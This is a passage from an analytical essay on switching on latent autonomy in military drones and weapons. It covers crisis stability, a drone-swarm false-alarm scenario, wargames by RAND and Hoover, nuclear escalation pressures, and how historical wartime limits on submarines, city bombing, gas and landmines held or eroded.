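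Even those three cases can be disputed. Trachtenberg's account makes the First World War look less like preemption, and Betts thinks the American attack that China feared would almost certainly never have come. The Korean case still counts, because Reiter's test is what the attacker believed, but if Betts is right, it shows the danger of acting on such beliefs.

A larger figure sometimes cited in this debate comes from Lindley (2006), *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, which estimates that 29 percent of 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker in later years, without thinking that an attack is imminent. Lindley's data can't separate the two kinds because they don't record how soon the attacker expected a threat. If three of the 23 wars were preemptive and the rest preventive,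 the estimate would be compatible with Reiter's. *Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that scholars undercount both kinds, partly because they don't want to suggest that dictators acted out of fear or that democracies planned to start wars.

The usual explanation for the rarity of preemptive wars is that war costs too much. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that the advantage of striking first can rule out a peaceful settlement only if it outweighs the costs of war. Suppose two equal states dispute a territory worth 100, and striking first raises either side's chance of winning it from 50 to 60 percent. If war costs each side 15, each expects 45 from striking first, so both would prefer to split the territory evenly. If war costs each side only 5, each expects 55, and no division can give both of them that much.

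Activation does a state much less harm than war, so the explanation for why preemptive wars are rare applies less strongly to activation. If starting a needless war lowers a state's payoff by 90, and waiting to be attacked lowers it by 10 more than attacking first, the threshold formula from the activation game implies that the state should attack only when it is at least 90 percent sure that the enemy is about to. With the game's original payoffs, the threshold for activating is 33 percent. Leaders are rarely certain enough to start a war, as the encyclopedia entry *Preemptive Strike* points out, but they may often be certain enough to activate.

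Leaders also avoid striking first because others will blame them. In 1914 France kept its troops about 10 km from the German border so that nobody could call it the aggressor. In October 1973 Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, refused to attack first because she didn't want to lose American support. A state that switches on autonomy in secret runs much less risk of blame, at least until one of its weapons kills someone by mistake.

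Reiter's count would also miss most changes of posture, because it includes only wars. It leaves out Austria's secret mobilization in Galicia in 1912, for example, which led to no war with Russia that year but frightened the Russian army and may have influenced its decisions two years later. The database of about 2,300 militarized disputes that Lindley used for part of his study might be a better source, since it includes threats and displays of force. But it would still miss steps nobody noticed, and it doesn't record whether a state acted out of fear that its rival was about to move.

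## Effects on crisis stability

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by attacking or escalating first. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, called a weapon destabilizing if it gave a state in a crisis more reason to launch a nuclear attack, especially before anyone had time to collect reliable information. Altmann and Sauer quote this definition and extend the idea to conventional war. They expect autonomous weapons to increase the risk that crises become wars and small wars become larger.

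Activating latent autonomy can lead to fighting in two ways. It can push a government to strike first, by making a surprise attack more tempting or waiting for the enemy's attack more frightening. It can also let weapons start or widen a fight that no government chose. CNA's *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* describes both dangers for unmanned systems in general. Leaders may be more willing to escalate when no crew is at risk, and states haven't settled how to treat one another's drones. In 2016, for example, China seized an American underwater drone as a danger to shipping, and the United States called the seizure unlawful.

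The incentive to strike first and the risk of a mistaken attack need different remedies. A state that hides and disperses its aircraft has less reason to strike first, but one of its patrolling drones could still mistake a fishing boat for an attacker.

### Before a war, at its outbreak and during it

Before any shooting starts, activation is most dangerous if it makes a surprise attack look more worthwhile. In the earlier example of preemptive war, a state should attack only if it was at least 90 percent sure that the enemy was about to attack. Suppose both sides activate swarms that could destroy most of an unprepared air force in one night. If this raises the extra harm from being attacked first from 10 to 60, while the harm from a needless war stays at 90, the state should attack once it is 60 percent sure. It may also become surer that an attack is coming, because it can't tell whether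 its rival activated the swarms to defend or to attack. The risk of an accident at this stage depends mostly on how close the activated weapons are to the enemy.

When fighting breaks out, leaders often don't know whether the first shots are a local clash or the start of a war. Requiring human approval to fire gives them a chance to find out, because they can order crews to hold fire. If crews have switched on autonomy all along a border, that order may reach the weapons late or, under jamming, not at all. Jamming is also likely to begin in these hours. Weapons programmed to search for targets when they lose their link would then start searching when leaders most wanted to contain the fighting.

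Activation may make little difference to stability during a long war. The two sides already attack each other every day, so neither gains much by striking first with weapons that both are using. Stability depends more on whether both sides keep sparing the targets they have left alone, such as a neighbouring country's ports. The drones in Ukraine that may have chosen their own targets don't seem to have led either side to escalate, though there is little evidence of how often crews used them that way. Activation could also make a war harder to end, because a ceasefire could collapse if even one swarm kept attacking.

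### Two swarms and a false alarm

Altmann and Sauer's main example of unintended escalation is a crisis in which two swarms of drones face each other.

1. Both sides believe that war could break out, and they deploy swarms close together.
2. A drone at that distance has a fraction of a second to respond to an attack, so both sides leave the response to software.
3. One swarm's software detects a false sign of attack, such as sun glint that looks like a rocket's flame, a sudden movement by the other swarm, or a malfunction.
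4. The software moves its drones out of the way or, because it may lose them if it waits, opens fire.
5. The other swarm detects an attack that is now real, and it shoots back.

Altmann and Sauer leave the fifth step implicit. After that step, each side's recordings would seem to show that the other had attacked, and both governments might honestly believe they were defending themselves.

The danger depends on how often the software raises false alarms. Suppose each swarm wrongly detects an attack once every 1,000 hours. If both patrol continuously through a two-week crisis, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49 percent. If a person had time to check each alarm and caught 95 percent of the false ones, the chance that at least one got through would be about 3 percent.

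An army can measure how often its own software mistakes a glint of light for a flame, but it can't test how that software will interact with an enemy's swarm without the enemy's software. Altmann and Sauer add that nobody could work out every possible outcome in advance.

They compare this with the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War, when American and Soviet warning systems registered sunlight on clouds or a training tape as an attack. People had time to find the mistakes because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction when his computers showed American missiles on their way. If two swarms were 500 metres apart, nobody would have time to catch such a mistake, since a small missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in less than two seconds.

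The scenario has some weak steps. Altmann and Sauer describe swarms as cheap and disposable, so a commander should fear losing one less than losing a squadron of bombers. Software that only dodged or retreated would often be good enough, unless the swarm was protecting something valuable behind it.

A fight between drones also needn't become a war. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The scenario is more worrying if the swarms can reach ships or bases with people in them.

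### What could stop the shooting

Altmann and Sauer point out that civilian algorithms already trigger each other. In April 2011, two sellers' pricing software raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one seller was charging about 0.998 times its rival's price and the other about 1.27 times its rival's. Either rule would have been harmless alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 in every round, enough to turn $100 into $23.7 million in 52 rounds.

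Opposing swarms could interact in a similar way. Suppose each shot leads the other side to fire 1.2 shots on average, and each response takes two seconds. A single mistaken shot would grow into volleys of more than 200 within a minute, if the drones had that much ammunition. But if one army's software fires 1.5 shots for each one it receives and the other's fires only 0.5, the shooting dies out, because 1.5 times 0.5 is less than one. One cautious side can stop the escalation, provided it doesn't lose its swarm by holding back.

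Altmann and Sauer's other example is the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones down by nearly 9 percent within minutes, and it recovered in less than an hour. Altmann and Sauer credit the recovery to "circuit breakers", rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast. American regulators later found that a five-second pause in one important futures market had given buyers time to return. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

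A pause in a market works because an exchange can stop everyone's trading at once. Altmann and Sauer note that no authority can do this to two armies. A government could program its own swarm to stop after 20 shots and wait for a person's decision, but if the enemy's swarm kept firing, the government might lose every drone during the pause. Military losses, such as a sunk ship, also can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel trades.

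Distance is probably the best substitute, because if the swarms stayed 10 km apart, the same missile would take 33 seconds to arrive, long enough for a person to refuse a shot. Short battery life would also end many exchanges between small drones within half an hour. A telephone call between governments would usually come too late to stop the first exchange, though it might prevent a second.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies shared information to avoid misunderstandings. He thinks that agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only slightly, and that a new one would work best in peacetime. He also notes that it is hard to convince a rival that an attack by software was an accident. Current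 rules leave gaps even for ordinary encounters. Tom Shugart, who ran a wargame on the subject at CNAS, told Breaking Defense afterward that some agreements require precautions an unmanned ship can't take, such as keeping a lookout on duty.

### What happened in wargames

The best-known wargame on autonomy and escalation appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the research organisation RAND. In its scenario, China dominates East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all four countries have AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether, if machines make decisions at machine speed, a conflict also escalates at that speed.

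Players could set how much autonomy their systems had, and they used the settings to show resolve. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a move-by-move account. During an exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, the Japanese and American side made the missile defences on its warships fully autonomous. China only watched. It later followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of the blockade, and it failed.

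China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, which sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship, and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". China fired missiles at the fleets near the Senkakus, causing more casualties, and declared victory when the fleets withdrew. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

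RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. It thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting. It considered machine decisions most dangerous when people were still on the battlefield, since mistakes would kill them and create pressure to retaliate. The Japanese and American side mostly kept people in charge, but this let China take the initiative.

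The moves in the game offer less support for the conclusion about speed. The Japanese and American side sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour was unacceptable, and the blockade confused the Americans because it was strange rather than fast. The warships' missile defences are the closest thing in the game to switching on latent autonomy, and they provoked no reaction. Their setting could work as a signal only if China knew about it.

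One game also can't separate the effect of human control from that of other differences between the sides, such as China's aims and its use of manned ships. RAND would have needed to replay the scenario many times, changing only the rule on human control. It called the study exploratory and recommended more games.

Few later wargames have varied human control of weapons. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 that varied what players knew about a rival's AI. Another RAND study, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), included remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, but in small ground battles that reveal little about crises.

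*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a more relevant game from Stanford's Hoover Institution. The paper mainly compares people with language models, but the human results are useful by themselves. In the game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the American president as Chinese militia boats faced a US carrier group near Taiwan. Each team recommended whether a new AI weapon should fire automatically, only help with targeting, or stay off. Lamparth and colleagues randomly told teams that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew had much or little training.

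Neither fact had a detectable effect on the teams' recommendations. This is worrying because accuracy and training should matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to activate such a weapon. But with about 24 teams in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, such as a rise from 30 to 70 percent in the share of teams choosing an option.

In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The experiment so designed can't show whether human approval prevents accidents, but it shows how people respond to one. Teams that had made aggressive choices in the first move did so again 94 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for teams that had tried to calm the crisis. The teams' choices also depended on whether China seemed to want escalation. An accident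 with an autonomous weapon may therefore be most dangerous when leaders on either side are already inclined to fight.

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes a Hoover game he joined in autumn 2025. The players, mostly congressional staff and China experts in Washington, advised President Xi on whether to switch on an AI system that could defend every Chinese ship in the region. The system had been 95 percent accurate in tests. Every group chose to require human approval and kept that rule as the crisis worsened. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans, so the players never learned whether their caution would have worked.

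This is some evidence against the idea that danger makes people give up control, but it isn't strong, because the players weren't losing real ships and had time to discuss the choice.

### The case that stability would survive

Horowitz would expect the result Keating describes. In his 2019 paper "When Speed Kills", he imagined that President Kennedy had enforced the 1962 blockade of Cuba with weapons programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the line. Such weapons might have made his threat more believable, much as throwing the steering wheel out of the window does for a driver in a game of chicken. But Kennedy would have had to trust them not to start a nuclear war by mistake. Keating quotes Horowitz's view that few things matter more to militaries in a crisis than "informational awareness and control over decisions".

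He developed the argument in 2026. He thinks many predictions of disaster assume that governments will act against their own interests. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike limiting their options when a conflict might escalate. This is a good argument against activating untested weapons in the first days of a crisis. It is weaker when crews already trust the autonomous mode, or when a commander will lose control anyway because the enemy is jamming the link.

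Horowitz also expects the danger to change as a technology matures. At first people trust it too much, then accidents and disappointments make them trust it too little, and eventually their expectations match how well it works. Activation would be most dangerous in the early period of overconfidence. The US Army's experience with Patriot fits this pattern only partly, because the Army's excessive trust grew after the automatic mode had seemed to succeed in war.

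Automatic defence might even reduce the pressure to strike first. Suppose two states have 100 attack drones each, and a surprise attack destroys 70 of the victim's drones before they take off. A state expects 100 hits if it waits to be attacked and 30 if it strikes first, so striking first spares it 70 hits. If both sides have automatic guns that stop 80 percent of attacking drones, a state that waits expects 20 hits. A surprise attack destroys only 14 drones, and the attacker expects about 17 hits from the remaining 86. Striking first then spares it only about 3 hits.

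If only one side has the guns, it can strike first and expect just 6 hits in return. Defence then makes an attack less damaging for a state that wants to launch one. The superpowers limited missile defences during the Cold War partly because they feared this effect.

Autonomy can also help a state to retaliate. War on the Rocks (2022) argues that autonomous drones would not depend on communication links that an enemy could attack, and that unmanned craft that can patrol for long periods might be harder to destroy. A government that expects such weapons to survive has less reason to use them early. Conventional drones that keep fighting after an attack on headquarters could similarly reassure a government, as Perimeter was supposed to reassure Soviet leaders about their nuclear missiles. But a rival can't tell whether such drones are meant for retaliation or for attacking first, because they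 can do both.

### Pressure on nuclear decisions

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of nuclear weapons, but a fast conventional war could still push leaders towards threatening or using them. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Keating that if AI helped the United States quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. Leaders who are losing slowly can send reinforcements, look for allies or negotiate. If they expect to lose within two days, a nuclear threat may be the only step that could work in time.

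Acton was describing better use of AI throughout a military, of which activation would be only a small part. Removing a 30-second approval from each strike doesn't shorten a two-month campaign to two days. Activation might do so if jamming had grounded one side's drones and autonomy suddenly let thousands of them attack.

Horowitz argues that nuclear-armed states already have plans for losing a conventional war, so a quick defeat wouldn't necessarily undermine deterrence. He makes an exception for countries that run their conventional and nuclear forces through the same command systems. An attacker trying to win the conventional battle might strike a radar or communications centre and unintentionally blind the enemy's nuclear forces. A person approving the strike could know that the site was off limits, but software would avoid it only if someone had programmed it to and it recognised the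 site.

Altmann and Sauer think swarms could also be used deliberately to threaten nuclear forces, by attacking missile launchers and perhaps helping to find submarines. Horowitz doubts this would work. A mobile launcher may have moved by the time a weapon arrives, and small underwater drones lack the power and communications to track submarines reliably.

Even a very good attack would probably leave some missile launchers intact. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and each has a 95 percent chance of being found and destroyed, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is about 0.6 percent, and on average five survive. An attacker should find those odds terrible. But the defender may fear being left with only five, and Altmann and Sauer expect nervousness to grow even if no attacker believes the strike would succeed.

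Automated planning could also shorten the time an adversary has to interpret a launch. Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute described to Keating a case in which an American long-range missile with a conventional warhead fails to launch, and software reassigns its target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The submarine's missile might arrive so soon that China would have seconds instead of minutes to judge whether it was nuclear. Human approval would help only if the person giving it noticed that the replacement would look much more threatening than the original.

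Horowitz thinks dangerous automation might tempt North Korea or Pakistan more than states that are confident they could retaliate. Switching on autonomy in conventional weapons could therefore lead a weaker nuclear power to delegate launch authority or prepare to launch on warning, even if it barely worries Washington. Faster detection might partly offset this by giving leaders a little more time to think.

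### When activation harms stability and when it helps

Switching on latent autonomy is most likely to harm stability when the states are equally matched and the weapons can destroy much of the other side's force in a surprise attack. The danger grows if those weapons operate near the enemy, and grows further if they can reach people or nuclear forces. A drone swarm patrolling beside a carrier group during a dispute over Taiwan would meet all of these conditions.

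Switching on latent autonomy should have little effect on crisis stability when the weapons stay far from the enemy, when the two sides are already fighting and the weapons attack only the same kinds of target as before, or when one side is so strong that neither gains much by acting early. It may also have little effect if everybody already expects it, as with a ship's automatic guns under missile attack.

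Switching on latent autonomy can improve crisis stability if it makes a state's forces harder to destroy without making them much better at a surprise attack. Short-range guns around an airfield do this best, particularly when both sides have them and keep them away from civilian air routes. The guns still have to distinguish friendly and neutral aircraft from attackers. Shooting down a neutral airliner early in a crisis would make war more likely, even if the guns protected the airfield.

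## Which wartime limits on weapons have held

States have often agreed to limit how they use a weapon in war, and they have kept some of these limits but not others. The United States abandoned its limit on submarine warfare within hours of entering the Second World War. Britain and Germany took almost a year to abandon their limits on bombing each other's cities, and during that war they never used poison gas against each other on the battlefield. In 2025, five European countries gave notice, while at peace, that they were leaving the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. Of these limits, only the American one on submarines was abandoned at the start of a war, which is when the argument about latent autonomy predicts it would be.

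### The rules for submarines

Navies have long attacked merchant ships to cut off an enemy's supplies. Under the old rules, known as prize law, a warship could fire on another warship without warning but had to give a merchant ship the chance to surrender. It could then search the ship, seize forbidden cargo and sometimes sink the ship after making sure the crew was safe. These rules suited surface warships, which had room for prisoners and little to fear from a freighter.

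A submarine depends on hiding. If it surfaces to give a warning, a merchant ship can ram it or sink it with a small gun. A submarine also has no room for another ship's crew. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes how Britain made the problem worse in the First World War. Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, while assuring the United States that the ships would never fire first. German submarines mostly obeyed the rules at first, then alternated between attack and restraint for two years. In January 1917 Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare, meaning attacks on merchant ships without warning. The United States declared war on Germany that April, largely for this reason.

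After the First World War, Britain proposed banning submarines, but France and others refused. The naval powers instead applied the old rules to submarines. Under Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. The major powers, including Germany, reaffirmed this rule in 1936.

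Radio had made the rule even harder to obey. Suppose a submarine needs an hour to stop a ship, check its papers and get its crew to safety. If the ship radios its position at the start, an aircraft flying at 150 knots from 100 nautical miles away arrives after 40 minutes.

In September 1939 Hitler ordered his submarines to follow the rule anyway, because he hoped to avoid a wider war. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped or sailed without lights near Britain. By October it was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction, according to political scientist Jeffrey Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994). Britain did the same to German ships from the spring of 1940.

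### The American order of December 1941

Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the US Asiatic Fleet, ordered unrestricted warfare two hours after the first Japanese strike on Pearl Harbor, according to the Naval Submarine League's *The US Decision to Conduct*. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, gave a similar order about two and a half hours later. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan* puts Stark's order at 5:52 p.m. Washington time and quotes it: "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare."

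Joel Holwitt, a submarine officer who wrote a history of the decision, says that for two decades American leaders had called nothing more foreign to their idea of freedom of the seas than unrestricted warfare (quoted in Navy Reads, 2016). But Stark hadn't improvised the order that afternoon. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Holwitt refutes the common view that the Navy resorted to unrestricted warfare only because of Pearl Harbor.

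According to Wisecup's (2010) review of Holwitt's *Execute Against Japan*, Admiral Edward Kalbfus recommended unrestricted submarine and air warfare against Japan in March 1941, using research by the Naval War College. The General Board, a panel of senior officers, rejected the idea, but Stark kept the report. He knew the State Department would never consent, so he didn't ask. He wrote to Hart, and his war planner briefed a submarine captain, who explained the policy to Hart in the Philippines. Stark met President Roosevelt briefly on the day of the attack and may have mentioned the order, but Holwitt found no evidence that they discussed the policy.

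This case supports the claim that a state's compliance in peacetime is weak evidence of what it will do in war. Until 7 December the country opposed unrestricted warfare in public and trained its crews to avoid it, and an observer could not have seen Stark's letter.

The case gives less support to the idea that states drop limits because they fear a rival will do so first. Japan was an island that depended on imported oil and food, so sinking its merchant ships was worthwhile whatever Japan did. The US Army had the same kind of motive when it turned on Patriot's automatic mode in 1991.

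An admiral could drop the old limit with one message, but it still affected the fighting because crews needed much longer to become good at what it had forbidden. By Wisecup's account, many American captains had believed that if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning, other navies would hunt them down as pirates. They had trained to attack fast, armoured warships, and very few of the tactics they eventually used against merchant ships existed before the war. American submarines sank far fewer ships in 1942 than in 1944, though faulty torpedoes were also a cause.

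### How restraint on bombing cities eroded

On 1 September 1939 Roosevelt asked the European powers to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. The restraint between Britain and Germany then weakened in steps.

1. Germany bombed Warsaw in September 1939, arguing that the existing rule protected only undefended cities. Poland could do little in return and managed just one air attack on Germany.
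2. Britain allowed attacks on German warships but not on targets on land. Hitler forbade air attacks on the British navy unless Britain attacked first.
3. On the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers hit Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident. On 14 May Germany bombed Rotterdam, killing about 1,000 people, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 dead. The next day Britain approved a bombing campaign against Germany.
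4. British crews aimed at refineries, railways and factories, but so inaccurately that they were in effect bombing cities. Germany replied with small raids on military targets.
5. On 24 August twelve German bombers missed factories and refineries east of London and bombed the city itself. Britain sent bombers to Berlin the next day, and Germany began its campaign against London in September.

At almost every step, a government could say that it was following the rule or responding to the other side. Scharre and Lamberth blame accident, miscalculation and emotion for the limit's final collapse. Legro is more suspicious of the British. The raid on London did little damage, and Churchill had already asked in July for the means to bomb Berlin by 1 September. If he was looking for an excuse, the limit might have ended that autumn even without a German mistake.

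If crews loosened a drone's search limits a little at a time, human approval could similarly disappear without anyone deciding to give it up altogether.

### Why armies held back their gas

A limit on gas had failed before. In 1899 governments had banned shells and other projectiles that spread poison gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German soldiers carried 5,730 canisters of chlorine to the front and opened them by hand, and Germany argued that the ban didn't cover canisters. The British used chlorine within months. Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of a French gas weapon may have encouraged Germany to act. French troops had tried tear gas grenades, and American newspapers had wrongly reported a French gas shell. If so, Germany dropped its limit partly because it expected France to drop its own first.

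Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 percent of the dead, and had little effect on the outcome. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use, though many governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas. By the Second World War, Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded. Yet the main European belligerents didn't use gas on the battlefield against each other, even while destroying each other's cities. Japan did use gas in China, which had none of its own, and Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust.

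The restraint on using gas held through several incidents that could have ended it. In 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas and killed some German soldiers. The German army assumed that Poland's high command hadn't ordered this, and a general stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The Allies censored the medical reports and prepared a statement that they would not use gas first. At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied gas store and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

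### Military culture and its rivals

Legro attributes the difference between London and Anzio to military culture, meaning a service's beliefs about the best way to fight. He argues that a service treats an accident as a reason to escalate if it favours the kind of warfare involved, and explains the accident away if it dislikes that kind of warfare.

The Royal Air Force believed that bombing could break an enemy's morale. Its early chief, Hugh Trenchard, claimed that bombing's effect on morale was 20 times its material effect. The German air force had prepared mainly to support the army, and it ignored the first British raids. Neither country's army liked gas, which slowed advances and brought civilian chemists into military affairs.

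British and German submarine crews differed in the same way. Germany had trained its crews to attack merchant shipping, and on the first evening of the war with Britain, one of them sank the passenger liner *Athenia* despite orders to spare such ships, killing 112 people. The British navy regarded submarines as a weapon for weaker powers. When the British submarine *Salmon* met the German liner *Bremen* that December, it surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, but a German aircraft chased the submarine away.

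Legro compares seven outcomes with the predictions of four theories. The theory based on military culture predicts all seven correctly. The view that armed forces always push for escalation gets three right. The security dilemma, in which each side's fear of the other drives escalation, gets two right and makes no prediction in one case. The result is striking, but all seven outcomes come from two countries in one war, and Legro already knew the outcomes when he decided what each theory predicted.

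The American submarine order is harder to explain with Legro's theory. He notes that the US Navy neglected the submarine between the wars, yet it was the quickest to drop the limit. But he was explaining how states respond to accidents, and the American order was deliberate. Culture may matter most when an event is ambiguous and officers have to interpret it. The Pentagon's planned autonomous warfare command could develop a culture that favours autonomy, and its officers might then be quick to read an ambiguous sign as evidence that a rival has activated autonomy in its weapons.

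Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on fear of retaliation. This fits the gas case well, because Japan used gas on an enemy that couldn't retaliate with it, and Germany and Britain didn't use it on each other. Their later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cites a broader study by the political scientist James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke a rule, the other almost always did too, and Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." But Britain and Germany could also bomb each other's cities, and fear of retaliation only delayed the bombing. Once each side believed the other had broken the rule, retaliation sped up the collapse of restraint.

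Another possibility is that gas wasn't very useful. Scharre and Lamberth think both sides knew it wouldn't change the outcome of the war. Legro found evidence against this. A British review in 1939 expected chemical troops to be busier than in the previous war, and the head of Germany's chemical forces thought gas gave a well-prepared attacker an advantage. Both accounts could be right if generals thought gas would help in some battles but not enough to justify provoking retaliation. Leaders' beliefs about a weapon also matter more than how well it works. Bombing didn't break civilian morale in either country, but Trenchard's successors expected it to.

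The clarity of the rule against gas also helped. Schelling pointed out that "no gas" is simple, whereas "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. The rule on bombing had these problems, because factories and railways stood among houses. Governments could also keep gas in guarded stores, while bomber crews were already flying near enemy cities with bombs on board. Clarity explains the submarine case less well, because captains could understand Article 22 but risked losing their submarines if they obeyed it.

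### Scharre and Lamberth's criteria

Scharre and Lamberth combine these explanations into two tests for whether a limit will succeed. The first is whether states want it, which depends on whether the weapon's horror outweighs its military value. The second is whether it is feasible, which requires a clear line, a rule that forces can obey, a way to check that others comply and, ideally, few countries that must agree. They find that legal status makes little difference, since states have broken treaties and kept unwritten understandings.

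A limit on latent autonomy does badly on most of these points. Jamming could make the autonomous mode very valuable and human approval hard to maintain. The line is already blurred, activation is hard to detect, and many countries make armed drones. Many people dislike the idea of autonomous weapons, but their dislike seems weaker than the long-standing horror of poison.

Scharre and Lamberth also find that states obey complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A limit that permits a drone but forbids one of its modes is the weaker kind of rule. They think restraint on gas, submarines and bombing might have been easier if armed forces hadn't already owned the weapons when war began. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently avoided this problem, because states agreed to it before any army relied on such lasers. It also left armies free to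 use lasers that dazzle temporarily. The ban has held so far, though many armies could probably make blinding lasers.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. By 2022, 164 states had joined, though the United States, Russia and China had not. Scharre and Lamberth suggested in 2022 that the war in Ukraine might make other countries regret giving up a weapon useful for defending their borders.

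Five of Russia's neighbours soon decided to leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The treaty requires six months' notice, so the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The Polish and Baltic defence ministers had said that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend themselves. Finland gave similar reasons. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

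These countries left before a war, and the treaty's withdrawal rule gave them a reason to. If a state is engaged in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period runs out, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the conflict ends. The drafters wanted to stop states from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. But the rule also means that a state that fears an invasion and wants to keep the option of using mines has to leave while it is still at peace.

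Ukraine had missed that chance. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but a withdrawal couldn't take effect during the war, so in July Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia, which isn't bound by the treaty, was using mines on a huge scale, and that nobody had foreseen such a war when Ukraine joined. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several other members objected, so Ukraine's legal position is still disputed.

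Ukraine's restraint may have failed well before that. In June 2022 Human Rights Watch found no credible information that Ukrainian forces had used banned mines. In January 2023 it reported that they had scattered thousands around Izium the previous year, while Russia held the town. Ukraine still had millions of old Soviet mines that it was supposed to have destroyed. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million, so they have to make or buy new ones before they can lay any. This supports Scharre and Lamberth's point about weapons already in stock, though Ukraine was also the only one of these countries under attack.

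### Scoring the cases

The scores below are rough judgments about how each case looked to the states that had to decide.

| Case | Capability in hand | Expected military value | Ease of detecting a breach | Fear of retaliation | Did the limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US submarines, 1941 | Yes, but crews lacked practice | High | High | Low | No, it ended within hours |
| City bombing, Britain and Germany | Yes | High in Britain, lower in Germany | High, but intention was unclear | High | For almost a year |
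| Gas, Britain and Germany, 1939–45 | Yes | Moderate | Fairly high | High | Yes |
| Landmines, the five states that left | Mostly no | Moderate to high | Moderate | Low, since Russia already used mines | No, they left in peacetime |
| Latent autonomy | Yes, or after a software change | Uncertain, perhaps high under jamming | Low | Moderate, if the rival notices | Unknown |

Latent autonomy most resembles the submarine case. In both, the state already has the weapon, and the limit covers only how crews use it. Obeying the limit also makes the weapon much less useful. A submarine that surfaces to warn a merchant ship gives up its concealment, and a drone that waits for approval may lose its target or its communications link. A commander can lift either limit with a short message, which officers can prepare in secret.

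The biggest difference is how easily others can detect a breach. Survivors and wreckage revealed that submarines were attacking without warning, but a rival may not notice for weeks that a weapon's autonomy has been switched on. Retaliation can't deter a breach that nobody detects, so in this respect a limit on autonomy looks weaker than the limit on submarines.

In another respect, a limit on autonomous weapons looks stronger than the limit on submarine warfare. A submarine that torpedoed a Japanese freighter without warning put its own side in no extra danger, but autonomous weapons may attack friendly forces. Gas had the same drawback. At Loos in 1915, the wind blew British chlorine back over British troops. If officers come to see autonomous modes the way their predecessors saw gas, as a nuisance that endangers their own soldiers and wins few battles, they may leave those modes off with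 little need for a rule. Better software would weaken that reason for restraint.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

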